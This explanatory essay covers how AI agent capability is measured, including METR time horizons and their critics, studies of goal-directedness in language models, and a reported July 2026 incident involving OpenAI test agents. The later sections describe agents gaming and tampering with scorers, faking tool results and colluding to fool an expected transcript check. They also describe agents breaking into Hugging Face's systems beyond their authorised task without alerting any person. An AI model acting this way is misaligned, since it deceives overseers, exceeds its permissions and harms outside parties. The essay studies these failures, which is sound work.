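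In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more generally that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Without such a scale, he argues, we can't say that progress is exponential or that one model was a bigger leap than another. METR's measure partly avoids this problem because hours are a proper unit for the length of a task. A person deciding whether to hand over an eight-hour job can use an eight-hour horizon without knowing how much "capability" it represents. But the objection does apply to reading a doubling of the horizon as a doubling of ability.

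### What the figures have been

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a short history of the 50% horizon:

- GPT-3.5: about 30 seconds
- GPT-4 (March 2023): 4 minutes
- o1 (December 2024): 40 minutes
- GPT-5 (August 2025): 3 hours
- Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 12 hours

These figures are now historical, and METR has revised some of them. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the margins of error of the old ones. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI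 Models* treats estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks as unreliable.

The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Faisal's figure of a doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so if it is right, the slowdown hadn't come by November.

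### Succeeding half the time and four times out of five

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with these systems is reliability, and that a graph requiring success only half the time doesn't address it. He also points out that a model that has "broken" the graph at 50% still has plenty of room to improve at 80%.

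METR does publish 80% horizons, and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to relate the two in 2025. Suppose a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as in the formula $p^t$ for the Tower of Hanoi. Its chance of success then halves over every further stretch of length $T_{50}$, so

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

$$T_{80} = T_{50} \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32\, T_{50}$$

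The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 58 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of three hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or two and a half minutes for that model.

The measured ratios are lower. The table's values come from different versions of METR's estimates, so the ratio within each row is more meaningful than a comparison between rows. The first and third rows use the original tasks, and the fourth predates the March correction.

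| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the 80% figure for Mythos. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

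A low ratio means that the curve is flatter than Ord's model predicts, with the language model failing more short tasks and completing more long ones. I think the most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a language model. For example, a model might fail at a constant rate within each task, but have a 50% horizon of 16 hours on the easier half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the harder half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 1 hour 51 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19.

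Raju and Netrapalli's work on repetitive tasks also suggests this. With two adjustable numbers set as in the simple case described earlier, their formula gives a ratio of about 0.66, twice Ord's. So success on one uniform task can fall more sharply than a constant failure rate would predict. The flat curves appear when METR mixes many kinds of task, which suggests that much of the flatness comes from the mixture.

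The curve may also be flatter because an agent that has understood a problem after an hour is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve too, because some of the "one-hour" tasks would really be ten-minute or four-hour tasks. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance. Commenters on the LessWrong post were puzzled that the two horizons had diverged after moving together for years, but the margins of error for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are wide enough that the divergence could be mostly noise.

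The flatness gives a stronger reason for caution about reliability than Ord's model would. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two values for Opus 4.5, puts the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, since a few badly specified tasks would be enough to produce it. But it shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours implies little about which tasks a model will almost never fail.

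### Too few long tasks

The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. The January version had 31 long tasks out of 228, which was still too few to measure the best models. For Opus 4.6, the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set did little to limit how high the estimate could go. Lee quotes David Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 study, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

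In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. She adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she had forecast that the best at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Despite her doubts about the new figure, it led her to think by early March that this forecast was much too conservative. That seems a sensible way to use a noisy figure. A true horizon at the bottom of the margin of error would be no advance on the previous best, but the middle of the margin was far above what she had expected so soon.

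The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help measure the time horizons of the strongest models. But it replaces one source of error with another, because the human times for the added tasks are estimates. Timing several experts for a full week on each of dozens of tasks would be very expensive.

### Who was timed, and on what

Witkin thinks the human times are the weakest part of the method. The 97 medium-length tasks had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each. METR recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, $50 to $100, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social network, to software engineers as a whole.

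The pay is less of a problem than he suggests, because METR added bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully, including one for beating everyone else's time. The small sample is a real weakness, but how much it matters depends on how the figure is used. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would distort the trend. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the study's authors has replied to the methodological critics and maintains that the central findings still hold.

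Witkin also raises the problem of contamination. About a third of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could check 35 of the 46 task families used for the graph and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. If newer models remember more of these solutions, some of the apparent growth in horizons comes from memory, the same problem that affected SWE-bench.

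His other main criticism concerns realism. Kwa and colleagues themselves list ways in which their tasks are easier than real work:

- A program can score them, so the form of the solution is fixed and there is little room for judgement.
- The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks involve a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely fatal.
- Nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

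They rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, because those tasks come closest to the work software engineers do.

The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, and a success rate without a task length can't be compared with a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also found that performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks. So the original evidence was stronger for models doing worse on messy work than for their improving more slowly at it. But a program could score even the tasks in the messier half. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions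 that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without automatic checks.

The judgement tasks in METR's November update directly test this worry, and the early results support Witkin. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. But there are still very few such tasks, and they can't yet show how fast models are improving because every model's work on them has been useless.

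### When the model cheats

When tests are scored automatically, a model can also pass without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected output or tampering with the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The difference is so large because a strong model's estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks. If cheating turns several of those from failures into successes, almost no failures remain to lower the estimate. The higher figure is also far beyond the longest tasks in the set, so it shows little except that the model passed nearly everything.

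Counting the runs as failures seems right for anyone who wants the work done, since a tampered score is useless to them. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. METR considers neither figure robust.

The cheating also complicates the distinction between answering and problem solving, because cheating can itself be a multi-step problem. To find and exploit a weakness in a scoring program, an agent may have to explore files, guess how the scorer works and test that guess. But METR measured how long humans take to do the intended task, not how long they take to find the exploit.

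### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Workplace records avoid some of these difficulties because they cover tasks that people wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

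OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Researchers may hand over more suitable tasks as they learn what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate, but they may also try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would lower it. OpenAI, which sells these agents, estimated both the success rates and the human times.

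The writer Ramez Naam reads the data as evidence that METR's graph badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% horizons expected from the models' general benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted.

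Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the particular task, while a researcher who knows the code can often do the same job much faster. Naam reports an estimate that this could make up to a tenfold difference. Even the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also compares the workplace data with extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured for the same models. He infers them from Epoch's index of general capability, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling.

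The choice of 80% matters at least as much, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of OpenAI's two groups of tasks (the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale) and fits METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Reported success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
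| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, or about once every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed. These 80% figures are extrapolated to well below two hours, so their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck. But they suggest that he and METR could both be right about growth. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much more dependable on short ones.

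The value of the first kind of progress depends on how long it takes to check the work. A 46% success rate saves a lot of time if a researcher can tell in five minutes whether an agent's three-hour job has succeeded, but none if checking takes as long as doing the work. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October, at list prices. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. Heavy use doesn't prove that the research is better, especially when the users don't pay for the computation.

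The success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring a training run may take a person several hours but require few decisions, which would explain why task length alone predicts success so poorly here. The same variety would also explain why METR's 80% horizons are so much shorter than its 50% horizons.

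OpenAI's interviews with its researchers suggest a further limit of time horizons, which don't measure the value of a brief suggestion very well. A suggestion that takes a minute to make would count as a one-minute task even if it rescued months of work. For GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas and said the models only helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review.

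## Block towers and grid mazes: measuring whether a model pursues the goal it is given

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An agent may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't use an ability it has, for example by skipping a test that would have exposed a mistake. A weak model doing everything it can could therefore have the same success rate as a strong model doing the minimum. To tell them apart, researchers need to estimate what each model could have achieved.

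### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares three average results:

$$G = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of choosing actions at random, and $R_c$ is the result the model would get by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

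In a made-up example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs give an average of 15 cm. With full use of its abilities the model would average 17 cm, but it actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is

$$G = \frac{16.2 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.6$$

The model has achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that it was capable of. Another model might measure blocks so badly that its towers could average 16.2 cm at most. If they do average 16.2 cm, that model scores 1, although its towers are no taller than the first model's.

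### Testing the parts of a task separately

$R_c$ is the difficult quantity to measure, because nobody can directly observe what a model would do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by choosing tasks that split into parts and testing models on each part separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
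| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All of the above |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model has the information that measurements are noisy and that repeating them helps. Averaging $n$ measurements reduces the error to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that of a single measurement. Measuring an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block once each would put them in the wrong order about a fifth of the time, while averaging ten measurements of each would reduce this to less than 1%.

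To find $R_c$ for the two-block tower, the researchers first had the model only estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which took the true heights from a real run, added errors drawn from those recorded, and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average true height of these pairs is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did when that was its only task.

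The tower-building task also tested whether the model could cope with disruption. The environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its replies.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. They also tried reasoning models but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

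### Measuring less when there is more to do

All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements but would proceed for now, then built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five measurements were above 10 cm, the maximum height of a block, so they were certainly wrong.

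Taking fewer measurements would be sensible if the model still chose the right blocks. The formula allows for this by scoring the towers, not the number of measurements. Most models scored below 1 on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the margins of error were too wide to rule out that they reached it.

No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers about as well in the full task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building by itself but did no better than other models on the full task.

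The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something general rather than specific to one task. Everitt and colleagues also had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, after which a model could start again or give up. Models with higher scores generally persisted more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Persistence is also an imperfect measure, because a language model can get stuck repeating an action, as some of the weaker models did when measuring blocks.

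The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering with a prompt to "really go for it" or one that said "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first improved the towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers fell well short of what the model's measuring ability should have allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect: encouraging prompts raised the motivation that models claimed to have for a task, and higher claimed motivation correlated with more effort and better performance. That correlation could arise simply because models claim more motivation for tasks they are good at.

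### Low effort, or a slightly different goal

The score depends on an accurate estimate of capability. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask needs less goal-directedness than a long task, so a model performs closer to its full ability on the subtask. If the model also falls short of its ability there, the researchers will underestimate its capability and its score will be too high. They also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. This happened occasionally with smaller models and may have made them look better than they are.

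Another assumption is that a model knows how to combine the parts. If it doesn't, a low score could reflect poor planning. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring the blocks before choosing an arrangement. But on the three tasks with two towers, every model needed a hint that its first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also found that longer prompts didn't explain the drop in measuring.

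A harder objection is that the model may be pursuing a slightly different goal from the one in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its replies short and finish tasks promptly. If its goal is to build a tall tower without taking too long, measuring each block once might be reasonable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and compare the model to an animal that saves energy while looking for food.

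Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is general. A tennis player who is trying to win may be hard to distinguish from one who is trying to win within a certain time. Any measure has to specify the goal at some level of detail, and they conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They accept that correcting for capability could, in theory, fix some faults of earlier measures, which made it hard to tell whether a system wasn't pursuing a goal or couldn't reach it.

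Their objection is a good reason not to read a score of 0.6 as the strength of a model's desire to build towers. It matters less to someone who wants to know how much of its ability a model will use on an assigned task. For that person, stopping early is the same shortcoming whether the model does it because it was trained to be brief or for some other reason.

### Evidence from newer agents

No one seems to have directly replicated the block experiment with newer models or with reasoning models, so its results may not hold for the systems of late 2026. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), which studied other tasks, GPT-5 mini spent far more of its early steps scanning and measuring its surroundings than other models did, and it finished in few steps with high scores. Qwen3 did little measuring and used up most of its energy allowance early on. So not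 all newer models gather little information.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that many agents gather too little information because developers usually optimise them to complete a task in as few interactions as possible, which discourages exploration that doesn't immediately help.

But some agents also explore badly when exploring is their only task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to learn as much as they could about an environment. The agents still missed a lot, and poor exploration sometimes made them worse at a later task. So a model that takes too few measurements in the block experiment may lack the skill of judging how much information it needs, rather than failing to use it.

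### A maze with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download. The model received a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Because the map showed the whole maze, the model did not need to explore, and the researchers could calculate the best moves at every point.

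The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open to densely walled. The model chose worse moves as the mazes got larger and the walls denser. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped its start and goal, performance didn't change significantly. The model therefore wasn't just relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

In one variant, a locked door blocked the way, so the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in 100% of runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The model could evidently take a detour when reaching the goal required one.

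The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but still collected the key in 17% of them. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key, though some random moves would also have gone that way.

Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A model with no preference between the routes would collect it about half the time. The model's success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. With no more than 100 pairs of runs, that difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

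Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association. Their explanation is plausible. In ARC-AGI-3, models similarly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. The result means that the assigned goal alone can't explain all of the model's moves, though it doesn't mean that the model wanted the key.

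### What the hidden states contain

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's hidden states from just before and just after its written reasoning. They trained one set of probes to reconstruct the map by predicting what was in each square.

Before the model reasoned, the best probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest mazes, but it was poor at locating walls. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%, and the positions of the model and the goal became harder to recover.

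The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against this blurred reconstruction of the maze. On average, 57.9% of those moves would have been right there. The researchers take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

This distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is fairly weak because the probe may have introduced some of the errors in the reconstructed map. In nearly every group of mazes, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. In the 7×7 mazes, 97.3% of moves were right on the real map and 90.1% on the reconstruction. The model must therefore have had better information about the maze than the probe recovered.

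Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use its guess about one move to help with the next. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from the model's states before reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from the states after reasoning. But it predicted longer sequences better from the states before reasoning. It got the next five moves all correct 7.3% of the time from those states, and less often from the states after reasoning.

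Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, so the hidden states contain some information about the route. But that is a low standard, because routes often continue in a straight line and a probe could beat it by repeating one likely direction. Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the maze and route towards a focus on the next move. That fits the task, since the model only has to write one move before it sees the map again.

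They also ran preliminary tests of whether the model uses this information, by replacing its hidden states with states from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer did, but only at the map's tokens or the token just before the move. As in Merin's experiment with cities and capitals, the probes could read information at positions where changing it had no effect, so their success doesn't show that the model uses this representation of the goal's location to reach the goal.

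### Pursuing a goal in conversation

In the block and maze experiments, a person chose the goal and wrote it in the prompt. A system could score 1 on every task of this kind and still do nothing without a prompt, or it could score badly because aims of its own interfered. Whether a model pursues an assigned goal is therefore a separate question from whether it has a goal that nobody assigned, though research on one is often cited as evidence on the other.

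In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a teacher or a travel agent and gather information about the person it was talking to. They compared it with a much smaller model, based on GPT-2, which they had trained by reinforcement learning on conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The reward depended on how the whole conversation ended.

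When asked to explain a concept, GPT-3.5 tended to begin with a long questionnaire, while the small model asked one short question at a time. Twelve people tried both. GPT-3.5 scored 2.9 out of 5 for asking useful questions as a travel agent, and the small model scored 4.0.

The researchers also ran the travel task with 50 simulated customers, each with one activity in mind. GPT-3.5's first recommendation was right 18% of the time, compared with 44% for the small model. By the end of the conversation, the gap had almost disappeared, with success rates of 82% and 86%. (The simulated customers answered more directly than real people tend to, which made the task easier.)

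In this study, GPT-3.5 usually reached its assigned goal, but inefficiently, by offering many suggestions instead of finding out what the customer wanted. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Everitt and colleagues cite the study for, that language models don't aim to accomplish any goal on their own. Hong and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to training that rewarded each reply separately, so the model got no reward for asking a question that would help three replies later. This explanation applies less well to the many agents that developers have since trained on the outcomes of long tasks.

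### Asking a model to choose its own goal

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tested the other question more directly. They put Qwen3-4B, a small model, in a harness with tools for reading and writing files and a memory file that persisted between runs. When a user gave it no task, the harness prompted it to propose one and then solve it.

The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for checking perfect and square numbers, all of them common exercises in training data. It often repeated a task because it hadn't recorded doing it. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept reading the same ones. When a user asked for more novelty, it changed its next task accordingly, but it didn't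 save the advice and soon lost it.

Nachkov and colleagues report these as observations, without success rates or comparisons, and results from a model with 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about the largest models. Some of the repetition came from poor note-taking. When the researchers told the agent to record each task, the actions it took and the outcome, its choices became more varied.

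Larger models can stay with a project they have chosen. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each, for ten rounds per run, and told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began with the behaviour of ant colonies, devised a search method based on it, wrote a program to test the method, and found four bugs by working through the code, which it could not run.

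The choice of project depended strongly on the model. All six runs with o3 and GPT-5 produced practical projects of this kind. All three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophical writing about the model's own nature, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider thinks training data is the most likely explanation and does not claim that the models are self-aware. No model asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session.

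Even these goals were partly prompted. Szeider's prompt described the model as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The harness also started a new round whenever the model finished one. The o3 run is good evidence that a model can choose a specific goal and work towards it for ten rounds, but much weaker evidence that the model would have started anything without being told to explore.

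People in experiments also get instructions, so comparing models with people is one way to see what is distinctive about models' choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions.

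People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B more often found a recipe that worked and kept making that potion. They made fewer mistakes than people during the game but did worse on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It scored nearly perfectly on the test, and its pattern of choices was closer to people's. Prompting GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reason before each choice made little difference to which goals they chose.

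Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to earn a reward. But the players didn't know a test was coming. A model that makes the same potion 100 times reaches its own goal on every turn, so it would do very well on a measure like Everitt and colleagues', which takes the goal as given. Unlike most of the people, though, it doesn't tend to set itself goals it can't already reach.

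## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and four accounts of what the agents were doing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Unlike the models with odd goals in the potion game and the block-tower experiments, these agents could do damage. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the incident is an unusually well-documented case of agents pursuing, or appearing to pursue, a goal that no person had assigned.

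Two detailed reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

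### The task and the boundary

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that the program's system protects. Under the instructions, agents could use only one specified weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had left out many of the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

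About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness can't lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared service for installing software, where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had also gained access to the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

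### The answer they didn't submit

Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified weakness. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one.

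The agents called a peer "poisoned" if the flag had already appeared in its transcript, and warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. One agent with a very large budget coordinated much of the work and assigned others to three main projects, which were attempts to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of the agents' own actions, and tamper with the scoring.

Some experiments put an agent's own task at risk. For example, an agent could set up a program that, after the agent had submitted its work and stopped, would report to the board on how the scorer ran. The agent would gain nothing from the report, and the program might spoil its submission. Other agents agreed to disable their own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. One that hesitated got a message saying that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds.

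According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. After one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds switched to the attack. Many of the runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

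The agents often wrote that this was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

### What the logs show about motive

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour for new recruits. Agents could give several reasons, and 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. When the classifier picked a main reason, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records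 for roughly 30%.

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it was also one of the two models in the attack. The two leading reasons are also hard to separate, because a record of another attempt might contain a solution, a clue about the scoring, or both.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, and calls the attempts to look them up online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also reports that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many were confident their task had no legitimate solution. Looking for answers therefore explains less of the attack than looking for a way past the expected check. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating, but the transcripts contradict this.

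The experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can leave out what caused a decision. But in METR's version of those experiments, models almost always wrote out the steps they couldn't do without writing. No model could plan a break-in lasting several days in a single forward pass, so the transcripts are good evidence about the agents' plans, such as what they hoped to find and what they would try next. The transcripts are weaker evidence about why the agents chose those plans. For example, an agent that called its own help "altruistic" may have been matching the tone of the board.

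About 7% of the transcripts also contain faked tool results. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests of a technique for fooling the scorer, but more skilful tampering might have escaped notice. The agents showed little concern that anyone would read their reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat more believable.

The strongest evidence about motive would come from changing what the agents believed. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, agents told that the scorer checks only the flag should submit the flag and stop. Adding one sentence to the instructions would test this. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

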